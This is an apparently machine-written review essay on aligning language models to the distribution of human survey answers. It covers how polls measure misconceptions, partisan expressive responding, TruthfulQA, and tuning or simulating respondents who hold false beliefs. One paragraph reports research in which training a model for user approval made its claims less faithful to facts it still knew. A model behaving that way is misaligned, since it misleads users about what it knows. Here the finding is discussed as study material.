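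When the National Science Board reports the share of correct answers to a factual question, it counts refusals and "don't know" as incorrect, so the remainder are not all false beliefs. Its *U.S. Public Perceptions of COVID-19 Research* (2022) nevertheless states that half of Americans believed in 2018 that antibiotics kill viruses. The true share must be lower, unless everyone counted as incorrect chose the wrong answer. The same report mentions a survey from early 2020 that separated people who did not know from people who held a false belief. More than 30% of respondents did not know whether antibiotics could prevent COVID-19, and only 7% thought they could. A model that matched the 50% figure by asserting the misconception in half its answers would assert it more often than the public believes it.

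Later editions of Indicators place less emphasis on facts of this kind. The National Science Board's *Public Familiarity with Science and Technology Research Processes*, from the 2024 edition, reports that 60% of American adults recognized the usefulness of a control group in a drug trial and 50% could identify a hypothesis. Both figures come from a November 2020 Pew survey.

The European Union runs a similar quiz. Eurobarometer's *European citizens' knowledge and attitudes towards science and technology* (2025) is based on interviews with 34,207 people in 35 countries in September and October 2024. Across the 27 member states, 67% said that humans developed from earlier species of animals, 18 points more than in the American survey of 2018. Europeans and Americans hardly differed on the antibiotics question, which 53% of Europeans answered correctly. Only 55% of Europeans rejected the claim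 that a cure for cancer exists but commercial interests hide it from the public.

Eurobarometer also reports that wrong answers on several items, including the one about antibiotics, have risen by seven to ten points since 2021. But many countries used online questionnaires during the pandemic. The method was completely different in 11 countries and partly different in another six, so Eurobarometer advises caution about the trends. People answering online can look up an answer or take longer over it, which they can't easily do with an interviewer waiting.

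Averages for the whole European Union also hide differences between countries. According to Kvarkadabra's *Eurobarometer o znanosti*, a summary for Slovenian readers, 43% of Slovenians think a cancer cure is being hidden and 40% think governments made viruses in laboratories to control people's freedom. The survey interviewed 1,004 Slovenians at home, and the response rate was 38.6%. Weighting can correct for the age or region of those who didn't take part, but not easily for distrust of official institutions, which might make people more likely to believe such claims and less likely to agree to an interview.

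### Knowing a theory and accepting it

The clearest evidence about wording comes from an experiment in the 2012 General Social Survey, described in the National Center for Science Education's *Evolution in Science and Engineering Indicators 2014*. The survey asked half the respondents whether it was true that "human beings, as we know them today, developed from earlier species of animals". The other half got the same statement with "according to the theory of evolution" in front. The share who said it was true was 48% without the preface and 72% with it. A similar preface, "according to astronomers", raised agreement that the universe began with a big explosion from 39% to 60%.

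Changing the species in a question about evolution has a similar effect. In an experiment reported in Science News Explores' *U.S. grasp of science is improving*, about three quarters of people answered correctly when the question was about elephants, compared with half when it was about humans. Since the biology is much the same, most of the difference must come from what people feel is at stake in the answer.

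Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale who studied how group loyalties shape views of science, argued that the standard evolution item measures people's identity rather than their knowledge. On the website of his Cultural Cognition Project, he reports that the preface raised correct answers from 55% to 81% in his data. He also found no measurable correlation between saying one believes in evolution and understanding its basics, and he says that people who reject the theory can learn it perfectly well. On this account, a devout respondent who answers "false" is expressing her faith and may know exactly what biologists think.

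The 2018 results support a weaker version of this. The National Science Board's *Correct answers to individual factual knowledge questions, by respondent characteristic* (2020) divides people into three groups by their score on nine basic science questions. Correct answers on evolution rise from 28% in the lowest group to 52% in the middle one, but only to 54% in the highest. Correct answers on antibiotics rise from 12% to 38% to 82%, but that item is one of the nine, so some of the increase is automatic. Correct answers on the origin of the universe, which isn't one of the nine, rise from 18% to 31% to 54%, though the sample was small. Knowing more science therefore seems to make people more likely to accept evolution up to a point, after which something else decides the answer, and the evolution question measures identity as well as knowledge.

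The preface might also give the answer away, since naming a theory hints that the statement belongs to it. The National Science Board's *Testing Alternative Wording of the Big Bang and Evolution Questions* (2018) tested this by checking how well each version predicted scores on the nine questions. People who got the prefaced evolution item right scored 1.7 points higher on average than those who got it wrong, compared with 1.1 points for the original version and 1 point for the version about elephants. If the preface had mostly helped people guess, the item should have predicted scores less well, but it predicted them better. The Board still warned that a cue in the wording can raise scores without measuring knowledge better. Since 2010 it has left both the evolution and Big Bang items out of its literacy score because, as NCSE explains, they may measure personal belief.

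Both versions are valid questions, the original about what happened and the prefaced one about what a theory says. Someone can answer the second correctly while rejecting the theory. If the preface gives few hints about the answer, the 24-point gap is roughly the share of Americans who know what the theory says but don't accept it. Recognising the scientific consensus is a separate matter, since 29% of adults in Pew's 2015 results said that scientists do not generally agree that humans evolved.

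| What pollsters asked American adults | Year | Share accepting evolution |
|---|---|---|
| True or false: humans developed from earlier species (NCSE) | 2012 | 48% |
| The same, prefaced by "according to the theory of evolution" (NCSE) | 2012 | 72% |
| True or false, without the preface (National Science Board) | 2018 | 49% |
| Agree, disagree or unsure that humans evolved from earlier forms of life (Carsey School of Public Policy) | 2021 | 58% |
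| Three statements, one with God guiding evolution (Gallup) | 2024 | 58% |
| Evolution or creation, definitely or probably, or not sure (Research Co.) | 2026 | about 47% |

Distributional pluralism doesn't determine which of these figures a model should match, because adding a preface to a statement makes it a different question. A perfectly matched model would therefore have said "true" 48% of the time to one version in 2012 and 72% to the other. A researcher testing a questionnaire would want this. But a person who types "did we really come from apes?" has used neither wording, and no poll gives the right share of "true" answers to her question.

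### Paying people to be right

If some respondents give false answers to show party loyalty, a small reward for accuracy should discourage them. *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) tested this with questions that Democrats and Republicans tend to answer differently, such as how the economy had changed under a particular president. In the first experiment, some respondents learned that correct answers would improve their chances of winning a gift card. The gap between the parties was about 55% smaller among them than among respondents without the incentive.

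In the second experiment, Bullock and colleagues paid cash for each correct answer, which reduced the partisan gap by about 60%. Also paying a smaller amount for "don't know" reduced the gap by about 80%. The extra reduction suggests that many partisans weren't sure of the facts and guessed in their party's favour when they had no reason to admit it. If 60% of one party and 40% of the other normally give a certain answer, an 80% reduction would shrink the gap from 20 points to four. A model that matched each party's unpaid answers would make their beliefs look five times as far apart as the paid answers do.

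Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot Be Serious*, found a similar pattern in two nationally representative surveys about economic conditions. They offered some people money for correct answers and asked others, on screen, to be as accurate as possible. Both treatments significantly reduced the differences between the parties' answers, though neither removed them. The request had this effect even though people lost nothing by ignoring it. Prior and colleagues conclude that many partisans treat a factual question about the economy as a request for their opinion unless something prompts them to do otherwise.

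In the days after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017, Schaffner and Luks showed Americans unlabeled photographs of the crowds at his ceremony and at Barack Obama's in 2009, and asked which had more people. *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?* (2018) reports that 15% of Trump voters chose the photograph that plainly showed fewer people, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's voters. Respondents could answer just by looking at the photographs, so it is hard to see these wrong answers as sincere mistakes.

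Berinsky (2018) reached a different conclusion in *Telling the Truth about Believing the Lies?* He studied two political rumours, that Obama is a Muslim (among Republicans) and that people in the federal government knew of the 9/11 attacks in advance (among Democrats). He ran several experiments, each designed to discourage expressive responding, in which people endorse a rumour merely to attack the other side, but none made much difference. He estimates that expressive responding on these rumours is very small, though somewhat more common among Democrats, and concludes that most people who endorse them believe them.

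Both results could be right, since the topics differ. Few people know how unemployment moved under a president who left office years ago, and a person with no firm belief can favour her party without misreporting what she thinks. By contrast, people have often heard a rumour about a president's religion and already accept or reject it. On this reading, people often answer expressively when they know little about a question, but rarely when they have a settled view. A developer would then have to establish which kind each question was before trusting its survey share.

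Paying respondents for correct answers doesn't necessarily reveal belief either. A respondent who wants the reward has to give the answer she expects the researchers to mark as correct, which may not be the one she believes. A creationist could say that humans evolved to get the money, just as he could say "true" to the statement with the preface. Payment is a better test for questions like unemployment, where few people think the official statistics are lies, than for some claims about vaccines or elections, where distrust of the official answer is a large part of the belief.

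These experiments do not show how many flat-Earth answers are expressive. Change Research (2025), an American polling firm, suggests that flat-Earth beliefs can be a way to reject the authority of science, but it offers this as one interpretation of its figures and did not test it.

### Careless and joking answers

Even a small number of people who don't take a survey seriously can distort a figure as low as 10%. Suppose that a share $c$ of respondents answer at random and the rest sincerely, and that the question offers "agree", "disagree" and "unsure". If a share $b$ of the sincere respondents believe the claim, the poll will show

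$$(1-c)\,b + \frac{c}{3}$$

agreeing with it. With 6% of respondents answering at random and no real believers, the poll would show 2% agreeing. Random answers could produce Hamilton's 10% by themselves only if 30% of his sample had answered that way, which is implausible after his checks for speed and contradiction. But people who are joking don't answer at random. If they agree with the silliest option every time, the last term becomes $c$ instead of $c/3$, and a tenth of the sample would be enough.

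Online polls can overstate how many people hold a false belief. Many recruit volunteers who earn small rewards, and some of these volunteers click through as fast as they can. In 2024 Pew described an experiment in which 12% of the adults under 30 in a poll of this kind claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Pew also re-examined a poll in which a fifth of Americans under 30 had agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When it put the question to a panel recruited by random sampling from postal addresses, 3% of the same age group agreed.

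Hamilton's respondents also answered online, through the survey company Qualtrics, and agreement with his three conspiracy claims was concentrated among younger people. Among Millennials, 18% agreed that the Earth is flat, while among people born before 1965 agreement with each of the three claims was between 0 and 7%. He suggests that younger people may spend more time in parts of the internet full of conspiracy theories. Insincere answers in volunteer polls would produce the same pattern, although his checks should have caught many of them, and his mixture of true and false statements made it harder to agree with everything unnoticed. The real share of flat-Earth believers is most likely below 10%, but measuring how far below would require a random sample.

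### How well people tell facts from opinions

A developer who matches populations only on questions of value also has to decide which questions those are, and might ask the public, or annotators drawn from it, to sort the questions. Pew's *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News* (2018) tested how well Americans do this by giving 5,035 adults five factual statements and five opinions. It counted a statement as factual if evidence could prove or disprove it, whether or not it was accurate. For example, the statement that spending on Social Security, Medicare, and Medicaid makes up the largest part of the federal budget was factual, and the statement that democracy is the greatest form of government was an opinion.

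Only 26% of respondents classified all five factual statements correctly, and 35% classified all five opinions correctly. Someone guessing would get a full set right about 3% of the time, so most people were not guessing, but a majority got no more than three or four of the five right in either set. Politics influenced the mistakes. The claim that Obama was born in the United States is factual by Pew's definition, and 89% of Democrats classified it that way, but only 63% of Republicans did. People who wrongly called a factual statement an opinion also tended to disagree with it.

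Mettler and Mondak (2024), in *Fact-Opinion Differentiation*, asked 2,500 Americans to sort 12 statements into facts and opinions. Of these, 45.7% got six or fewer right, which is no better than the score expected from guessing. Guessing would give a score that low about 61% of the time, so the public as a whole did better than chance. The direction of the errors is more serious, because the more hostile people were to the other party, the more they classified their own side's claims as facts and the other side's as opinions.

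Partisan errors in telling facts from opinions don't cancel out when a developer combines many people's judgments. A partisan majority of annotators would tend to label a rival party's accurate claims as opinions and their own value judgments as facts. Politically sophisticated people did better in Mettler and Mondak's study, so a developer could train annotators or choose well-informed ones, as Chen and colleagues' scheme for labelling issues seems to need, but such a panel would no longer be representative of the public.

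### Which people, which wording, which incentives

Poll results depend on who is surveyed, even when everyone agrees on the question. NCSE lists shares of correct answers on evolution that range from 44% in Russia in 2003 to 78% in Japan in 2011. If a company matched its model to each public separately, the model would give different accounts of the same biology in the two countries. Matching it to the company's own customers instead wouldn't avoid the problem. Hamilton found in 2025 that people who look for science information on social media or through AI programs hold more conspiratorial views than those who use search engines, Wikipedia or science articles. An assistant matched to such users would draw its answers from a group that is wrong more often than average.

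The developer would also have to choose a wording and defend it. A statement that begins "according to the theory of evolution" measures what people have learned, so it would be a strange basis for claims about what they believe. Without that preface, the answers combine belief about the past with a declaration of faith, and a model matched to the answers can't reproduce one without the other. Asking people to explain their answers would help separate the two, but it would cost much more than a multiple-choice poll.

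How a poll pays respondents and handles uncertainty should depend on what the results are for. A researcher who wants simulated respondents to predict next month's poll should copy that poll's conditions, and may even want the careless answers. To describe beliefs, it would make more sense to pay respondents for accuracy, pay them something for "don't know", and remove those who failed attention checks. The model should then answer "don't know" as often as people do. This would be odd for an assistant, because it may well be able to answer correctly on a question like whether antibiotics kill viruses, and the users who ask are often the people who said they didn't know.

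## Experiments on matching models to human answers

Once a developer has chosen a population and a survey, researchers can measure the effects of matching a model to the survey answers. They can train a model on people's answers and check whether it becomes less truthful, or ask it to stand in for misinformed people and check whether it makes the same mistakes. Most studies do one or the other. Few measure both how closely a model matches a population and how accurately it answers factual questions, and those that do mostly use small models.

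### Model size and popular misconceptions

In 2021, Lin and colleagues published TruthfulQA, the best-known test of whether imitating people makes models less truthful. They wrote 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and finance, that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. They tried the first batch on the largest GPT-3 model, threw out the questions it reliably got right and kept 437. They wrote the other 380 after seeing which questions it got wrong. With its best prompt, this model was truthful on 58% of the questions. A single human participant, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access, was truthful on 94%, so that figure doesn't show how often the public is right. A model that matched ordinary survey respondents would presumably score much lower than 94%.

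Larger models generally did worse. The largest model in one open-source family was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only "You smash a mirror", and the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. Part of the small models' advantage came from empty answers like the first, which assert little and so are seldom false. Lin and colleagues had designed the questions to mislead a large GPT-3, so they also tested whether the questions exploited some weakness other than imitating human misconceptions. They wrote trivia questions with the same form but no misconception behind them, and the larger models did better on those. This suggests that larger models did worse on the original questions because of the misconceptions rather than the phrasing.

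Ren and colleagues noted that still larger models reversed this pattern. Web text contains both popular myths and corrections of them, and a more capable model may be better at using the corrections. Developers also now train models to do far more than imitate web text, as Lin and colleagues had recommended. But the questions and their answers have been public since 2021, so later models have probably seen them in training, and a high score today is weaker evidence of truthfulness than it would have been then.

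A study of logic suggests that a model trained to imitate human text can reason more accurately than the average person. In *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023) gave Google's PaLM 2 models pairs of premises and asked what follows. These models had only been pretrained, so they had not been rewarded for correct answers. On the problems that have a definite conclusion, people were right about half the time and the best model about 75% of the time.

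The models still made some of people's most common reasoning mistakes, and the larger models were somewhat more prone to them. For example, from "no artists are bakers" and "all bakers are chemists", people overwhelmingly conclude that no artists are chemists. Only 3% give the valid conclusion, that some chemists are not artists. The models also almost never answered "nothing follows", even when that was correct.

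### From varied answers to longer ones

Most people use assistants that developers have trained further after pretraining, and this training changes how the models handle disagreement. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared the pretrained version of Meta's seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 with its chat version. They asked each model 434 short yes-or-no questions on disputed subjects and drew five replies to each question. GPT-4 then sorted the replies into "yes", "no", "both" and "other".

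Most replies from the pretrained model took one side, and a second reply to the same question might take the other. Most replies from the chat model covered both sides, and its five replies to a question tended to agree with one another. The chat model's replies were also about eleven times as long. Lake and colleagues describe this as a shift from distributional to Overton pluralism, since the range of views that had been spread across several replies now appeared within each one.

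They also checked whether the shift lost anything of value. When the pretrained model's reply contained material missing from the chat model's reply, GPT-4 usually rated it unhelpful, so most of the lost material seems to have been of little use. Putting example answers and a few hints about content in the prompt also made the pretrained model write much like the chat model, without further training. This suggests that alignment training mostly changes which answers the model gives, not what it has learned. The experiments used small models from 2023 and relied on another model as judge, but the pattern fits how current assistants reply to political questions.

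The change makes replies more truthful on some questions but may make them less truthful on others. The chat model is less likely than the pretrained model to tell a user flatly that a false claim is true. GPT-4 rated the factual quality of the replies at 2.3 out of 5 for the pretrained model and 4.3 for the chat model. But the disputed questions included whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark. A reply that gives both sides of that question equal weight creates a false balance, yet it is scored as a success when "both" replies are counted.

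### Tuning a small model on opinion surveys

In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Nelson Jo, an independent researcher, moved a model's answers towards the distribution of human answers and measured the effect on its knowledge. Jo used the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 and 1,506 multiple-choice questions that Pew had asked Americans about politics, religion and culture. One question was about what priority the government should give to spending more on education, and 53.8% of respondents chose "a top priority" while 3.9% chose "should not be done".

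Jo trained the model on 70% of the questions, using the cross-entropy loss with the survey shares of each answer letter as the target. Jo used another 15% to choose the best version of the model and tested it on the last 15%. The score was the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability would have to move, and how far along the scale of options, to turn the model's answers into the public's. A model that is wrong by one step on the scale therefore scores better than one that is wrong by three.

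On the test questions, the average distance fell from 0.22 before training to 0.13 afterwards. For comparison, Jo also flattened the original model's probabilities without retraining it. Using the same adjustment for all questions reduced the distance to 0.17. Adjusting each question separately reduced it to 0.11, but this required already knowing each survey result, which would make the model pointless. The tuned model did better than the single adjustment, so it had learned something about American opinion that carried over to new questions.

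In a further experiment with eight topics, tuning on any one topic also brought the model closer to the public on almost all the others. Tuning on politics or COVID-19 had an especially large effect on questions about trust. This matters for proposals to match populations only on questions of value, because training on those questions may also change the model's answers to others.

Jo then tested the tuned model on MMLU, a general knowledge test with 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Jo reports results for 15 subjects picked at random. On almost all of them, the model gave fewer correct answers than before tuning and spread its probability more evenly over the options.

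This result doesn't show that the model acquired false beliefs, even though it looks like the predicted harm from matching. The survey asked for opinions, so the training data contained hardly any false statements of fact to learn. Jo suspects a simpler cause, which is that both tests ask for a letter. Training that spreads probability over A, B, C and D on opinion questions may have confused the model about letters in general. A count of correct answers can't distinguish this confusion from popular errors. To do that, one would need to check whether the model shifted towards the wrong answers that people favour or missed in any direction. Jo also asked eight open questions, such as what the scientific method is and what the capital of France is, and drew a hundred replies to each. The tuned model's replies showed no discernible difference from the original's, though only a badly damaged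 model would get a question as easy as the capital of France wrong.

Jo's other experiment, which trained a model on survey answers from *Family Feud*, supports the same conclusion. In this American television game, contestants guess the most popular answers to survey questions. When 100 people were asked to name something people read besides books, 49 said magazines, 43 said newspapers and 4 said road signs. After the training, the model's MMLU scores rose and it became more confident. Popular answers are correct by definition in this game, so the training should have damaged the model's knowledge if copying popular answers does that. Jo suggests that the answers contain much everyday knowledge, and that training on written words did not affect how the model handles letters.

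Training on *Family Feud* did cause other damage. The model began telling jokes without the punchline and left about a third of its short stories unfinished, probably because it had learned to stop after a few words. *InstructReplay* (2026) reports a similar effect across 60 versions of three models tuned on short factual answers. Versions whose replies shortened more also tended to lose more accuracy at following instructions (a rank correlation of 0.77). The paper's hypothesis is that short training answers change how a model replies much more than they change its stored knowledge, which is close to Jo's explanation for the lower scores.

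Jo concedes that it is unclear how to test either explanation rigorously. The model is also tiny, and the same training might not disturb a model with hundreds of times as many parameters.

### Larger models and other human data

The closest thing to an answer comes from Centaur, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 trained on Psych-101. This dataset contains more than ten million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. According to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), Centaur predicted the behaviour of new participants better than models psychologists had built for particular tasks. *Centaur* (2024) reports that after the training, the model's scores on standard benchmarks held steady and its score on TruthfulQA rose significantly.

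A large model can therefore learn to copy a great deal of human behaviour, errors included, without becoming less truthful or generally worse. But most of the choices in Psych-101 come from tasks like picking between two gambles or remembering a list, which involve few false beliefs about the world, so the result doesn't show what would happen if the data were full of answers about vaccines and the age of the Earth.

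Ordinary internet posts are closer to that case, and tuning on them gave a worse result. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) tuned a 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on about 232,000 posts from Moltbook, a forum where nearly all the users are AI agents. For comparison, they separately tuned it on an equal number of Reddit posts written by people. Before tuning, the model picked the true answer on 36.6% of the questions in a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. After tuning on the Reddit posts, it scored about 21%. After tuning on the agents' posts, it scored between 19% and 23%, depending on how heavily they tuned it.

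The Reddit result looks more like training disrupted the model's ability to choose between answers than like the model learned people's misconceptions, although it could be a mixture of both. Training on text written by AI agents did much the same harm. With four or five options per question, 21% is also about what guessing would score, and a model that had learned the public's errors should do worse than guessing on questions chosen because people get them wrong.

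Tuning causes some loss of truthfulness with many kinds of data. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports that standard tuning on new knowledge lowered the TruthfulQA score of a four-billion-parameter model by 13.9 points. A method that adjusts the size of each training step reached nearly the same accuracy on the new material and lowered the score by only 2.6 points. An experiment that tunes a model on human answers and finds a drop in truthfulness therefore needs a control, ideally the same amount of training on accurate answers in the same format.

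Tuning a model on answers can also change the beliefs it expresses in other situations. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters on short reactions to everyday events like a late bus. Each set of reactions reflected one belief about oneself, such as being incapable. The models then chose replies expressing that belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often in kinds of situation the training had not covered. Models trained on the "incapable" reactions were also three to six times as likely as those trained on the opposite belief to answer "I don't know" to factual questions they had previously got right.

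Training a model on a population's false answers could, by the same mechanism, give it something like the outlook behind them. But the effect weakened when the researchers mixed in replies based on a second belief. Survey answers come from people who disagree, so training a model to match them may instil less of any one outlook than training it on a single consistent believer would. The risk is presumably greater when nearly everyone shares an error, because the answers would be consistent. No one seems to have tested this with beliefs about facts.

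A model can also start making less truthful claims without losing its knowledge of what is true. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) studied a model before and after training to please users. A measure of how closely its claims followed the facts it had seen, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.575 to 0.269, yet multiple-choice questions showed that the model could still tell what was true. Training for approval is a different route to falsehood from training a model to copy people's answers, but the result shows why testing what a model says does not establish what it has learned.

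Researchers who build matching methods rarely check whether the resulting answers are true. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a method that generates several viewpoints for each demographic group in a country and combines them into an estimate of national opinion. On questions from 131 countries, including a separate set on health and the environment, its estimates were 8 to 26% closer to the survey results than those of an earlier method. They mention that attitudes to vaccination vary "even when the medical evidence is clear". Their score rewards reproducing that variation, which is appropriate for forecasting public opinion, but it doesn't penalize answers that the evidence contradicts. If a company used the method to produce an assistant's replies, the score would not show whether those replies were false.

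### Simulated people who know too much

Researchers simulating survey respondents have the reverse problem, because the model may be too accurate. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) had models act out four classic experiments. They gave each simulated participant a title and a surname, such as Ms. Olson, and let the model fill in what that person did. Three of the experiments produced roughly the same results as they had with real people. In Stanley Milgram's obedience study, 26 of 40 participants kept giving what they believed were electric shocks until the end, compared with 75 of 100 in the simulation.

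The fourth experiment concerned the "wisdom of crowds", the finding that the median of many people's guesses is often close to the truth even though individual guesses vary widely. Aher and colleagues put ten general-knowledge questions to the simulated participants, including the melting point of aluminium. Hardly anyone knows this figure, but most of the simulated people answered exactly 660 degrees Celsius. With the most advanced models, among them ChatGPT and GPT-4, the median answer to every question was exactly right and the middle half of the answers were identical. Aher and colleagues call this hyper-accuracy distortion. They did not find it in the older models they tested, and they suspect it comes from training meant to make models more truthful.

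In another example, they asked GPT-4 for a story about a five-year-old who wonders how long a trip to the moon would take. The child divides 238,900 miles by 60 miles an hour, gets 3,982 hours and converts this to 166 days. The arithmetic is all correct, which makes the child unrealistic for a five-year-old.

*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) found the same distortion when it simulated respondents to a European survey about retirement. One question asks how much a savings account holding €2,000 at 10% interest will contain after two years. Simulated respondents described only by their demographics gave the correct €2,420 almost every time. Those whose descriptions also included some of a real person's survey answers sometimes left out the interest on the interest, a common human mistake, but they were still right far too often and never said "don't know". A pilot study with such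 respondents might lead a pension fund to overestimate how well its customers understand compound interest.

Asking a model for the whole distribution of answers avoids part of the problem, since the model can report that many people get a question wrong without getting it wrong itself. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared this approach with simulating people one at a time, using questions from the General Social Survey, the American survey that includes the science quiz. When Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 gave one answer for each simulated person, the distance between its answers and the real ones was 0.090, where zero is a perfect match. When it gave the share of people who would choose each option, the distance was 0.011. This agrees with what Meister and colleagues found with older models on opinion questions.

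The researchers learned little about individuals from either approach. With single answers, the model correctly predicted a particular person's reply 58.7% of the time, compared with 58.9% for a simple table of the usual answers in each demographic group.

### Simulating people who believe false claims

Researchers who study misinformation need simulated people who believe the same false claims as the people they represent. *BELIEFSIM* (Borah, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict which Americans would believe a claim, using two sets of real judgments. In one set, 318 people each judged three rumours about news events and natural disasters. In the other, 409 people judged the same 100 claims from a standard test of susceptibility to misinformation.

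For each judgment, a model had to predict whether the person had called the claim true or false. In some runs it received no information about the person, and in others it received a demographic fact such as age group or education. Some runs with a demographic fact also included that group's most common answers to the World Values Survey, an international poll, on topics such as religion and whether science has made the world better off.

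Demographic facts alone made the predictions slightly worse. Adding the group's typical beliefs raised average accuracy on the rumours from 56.8% to 65.6%, and on the standard test from 88.9% to 90.9%. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because Borah and colleagues tried seven kinds of belief and reported whichever worked best. Even so, a group's beliefs seem to be a better guide than its demographic label.

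The researchers then trained models in two steps, first to predict how each demographic group answers the World Values Survey and then to predict individual judgments of claims. The best model reached 92.4% on about 7,000 judgments by people it had not seen, while the same model reached 72% with ordinary one-step training. The two-step training also reduced stereotyping. Before it, one model changed its prediction in a third of cases when the researchers switched a person's level of education, even on claims that both education groups had judged alike. Afterwards it almost never did. But the claims in the final test came from the same pool as the training claims, so the result shows that the method works for new people but not whether it works for new falsehoods.

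The high scores on the standard test are also weaker evidence about false beliefs than they seem. A model given no information about the person was already right 88.9% of the time, so the respondents' answers must have been highly predictable from the claims alone. Suppose that 30% of people believe a false rumour. A model that predicts disbelief for everyone is right 70% of the time but simulates a population with no believers. A model that picks 30 people in 100 at random to be believers reproduces the population's rate of belief exactly, but it matches individuals only 58% of the time, since $0.3^2+0.7^2=0.58$. Accuracy on individuals therefore favours the model with no believers, although a researcher studying how a rumour spreads would need the model that includes them.

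Borah and colleagues also compared how well models judge whether a claim is true with how well they predict people's judgments of it. xAI's Grok-4-Fast identified the truth of 97.7% of the claims in the standard test but predicted only 88.6% of the participants' judgments. On the rumours the figures were 66.8% and 58.6%. Several smaller models were better at predicting people's judgments than at judging truth. One with three billion parameters predicted 94.1% of the judgments and identified the truth of 91.1% of the claims. Being better at judging truth therefore doesn't necessarily make a model better at predicting what people will get wrong.

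The researchers tested whether a model that was confident a claim was false had trouble playing someone who believed it. On false claims, greater confidence went with slightly better predictions overall, because most participants were sceptical too, but with worse predictions for those who believed the claims. The correlations were only about 0.1 and almost disappeared once the model had seen two other judgments by the same person.

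Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, used a richer survey from South Korea. In May 2020, 1,466 people rated 18 false and 18 true claims about COVID-19 on a scale from 1 ("not accurate at all") to 4 ("very accurate"). The researchers had detailed profiles of the respondents, covering their politics, thinking styles and sources of news. They set aside 74 respondents as a pilot group and tried to reproduce the answers of the other 1,392.

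The real respondents gave the false claims an average rating of 2.04 and the true ones 3.13. A model that received each person's profile and rated all 36 claims at once gave averages of 1.77 and 3.45. The simulated Koreans were better at telling true claims from false ones than the real Koreans were, with a gap between the two averages about 50% larger. When the same method asked about one claim at a time, the averages were 2.01 and 2.98, so changing the prompt removed most of the excess scepticism towards false claims.

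| How Choi and colleagues produced the ratings | False claims (average) | True claims (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 2.04 | 3.13 |
| Prompt with a profile, all claims at once | 1.77 | 3.45 |
| Prompt with a profile, one claim at a time | 2.01 | 2.98 |
| Tuned on 74 people, model writes the rating as text | 1.57 | 3.21 |
| Tuned on 74 people, added classifier picks the rating | 2.01 | 3.23 |

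Training on the 74 pilot respondents gave the best results and some of the worst. Choi and colleagues tuned two versions of Qwen3, an Alibaba model with eight billion parameters, that differed only in how they produced ratings. The version that used a small added classifier to choose the rating reproduced the spread in people's ability to tell true from false more closely than any other method. The version that wrote the rating as text did worse, and its ratings showed even less belief in false claims than the untuned model's. Each version was trained only once, so chance may explain some of the difference, but training on human answers evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will match them.

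Even the best version of the simulation did poorly on individuals. The correlation between a simulated person's ability to tell true from false and the real person's was 0.37, which accounts for about 14% of the variation. Choi and colleagues also scored how well the simulation reproduced the links between people's traits and their judgment, with 1 as a perfect score. It scored 0.85 for the whole sample but 0.40 for conservatives. The sample had only 215 conservatives, and their true score could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 0.65. If the gap is real, someone using the simulation to design a campaign against misinformation would misunderstand one of the campaign's target audiences.

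Both projects treat the survey answer as the person's belief. To the extent that respondents were guessing or showing loyalty to their side, a faithful simulator learns to reproduce those guesses and displays of loyalty.

### Separate settings for assistants and simulators

A truthful assistant can be poor at simulating people, and the training that makes it a good assistant seems to be part of the reason. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared pretrained models with versions that developers had trained further. The pretrained version predicted human behaviour better in almost every pair, whether the later training had taught the model to follow instructions, reason or handle images. The average differences were small, but the gap grew across successive generations of Qwen models, while the pretrained versions became more human-like.

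Training a model on human preferences does not make its replies more like people's, because people prefer answers that they would not write themselves. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) found that this training could make the replies less like people's. Training on replies that people had written made the length and variety of the model's replies more human, even on a website whose posts it had not trained on.

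A developer who needs both kinds of model has several options. The simplest is to keep one assistant and ask it about one claim at a time, or ask it for the distribution instead of individual answers. The developer can also start from a pretrained model, or train a model further with a method designed to keep the variety in its answers. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports that models trained this way follow a distribution given in the prompt about as well as pretrained models do, while ordinary instruction-tuned models have difficulty doing so.

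*Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) found that tuning a model on answers from as few as 30 people could make its simulated answers more varied and realistic. However, none of the tuned models reproduced the statistical results of the original study, so the paper recommends using them to test questionnaires and plan sample sizes, not to replace participants.

It would be risky to train the misconceptions into the assistant and rely on a label such as "this is what a respondent would say" to keep them out of its own answers. In their experiments on beliefs about oneself, Wu, Li and colleagues also presented the training sentences as another person's thoughts. The belief still spread to the model's other replies, at about three quarters or more of the strength it had when the sentences were presented as the model's own. If beliefs about facts behave similarly,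 an assistant trained to play misinformed respondents might become slightly misinformed when it speaks for itself.

The usual technique for tuning a model with little compute can avoid this problem. It leaves the original model unchanged and stores what the model has learned in a small separate set of numbers, which an operator can load for a simulation and remove afterwards. Choi and colleagues used this technique for their Korean respondents. Some products would need both the simulator and the assistant in the same conversation. Aher and colleagues mention a science tutor, which has to know the melting point of aluminium and also expect that its pupils don't. Such a tutor could use the simulator to predict which mistakes a class is likely to make, and the assistant to explain the correct answer.

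## Experiments on truthful answers to contested questions

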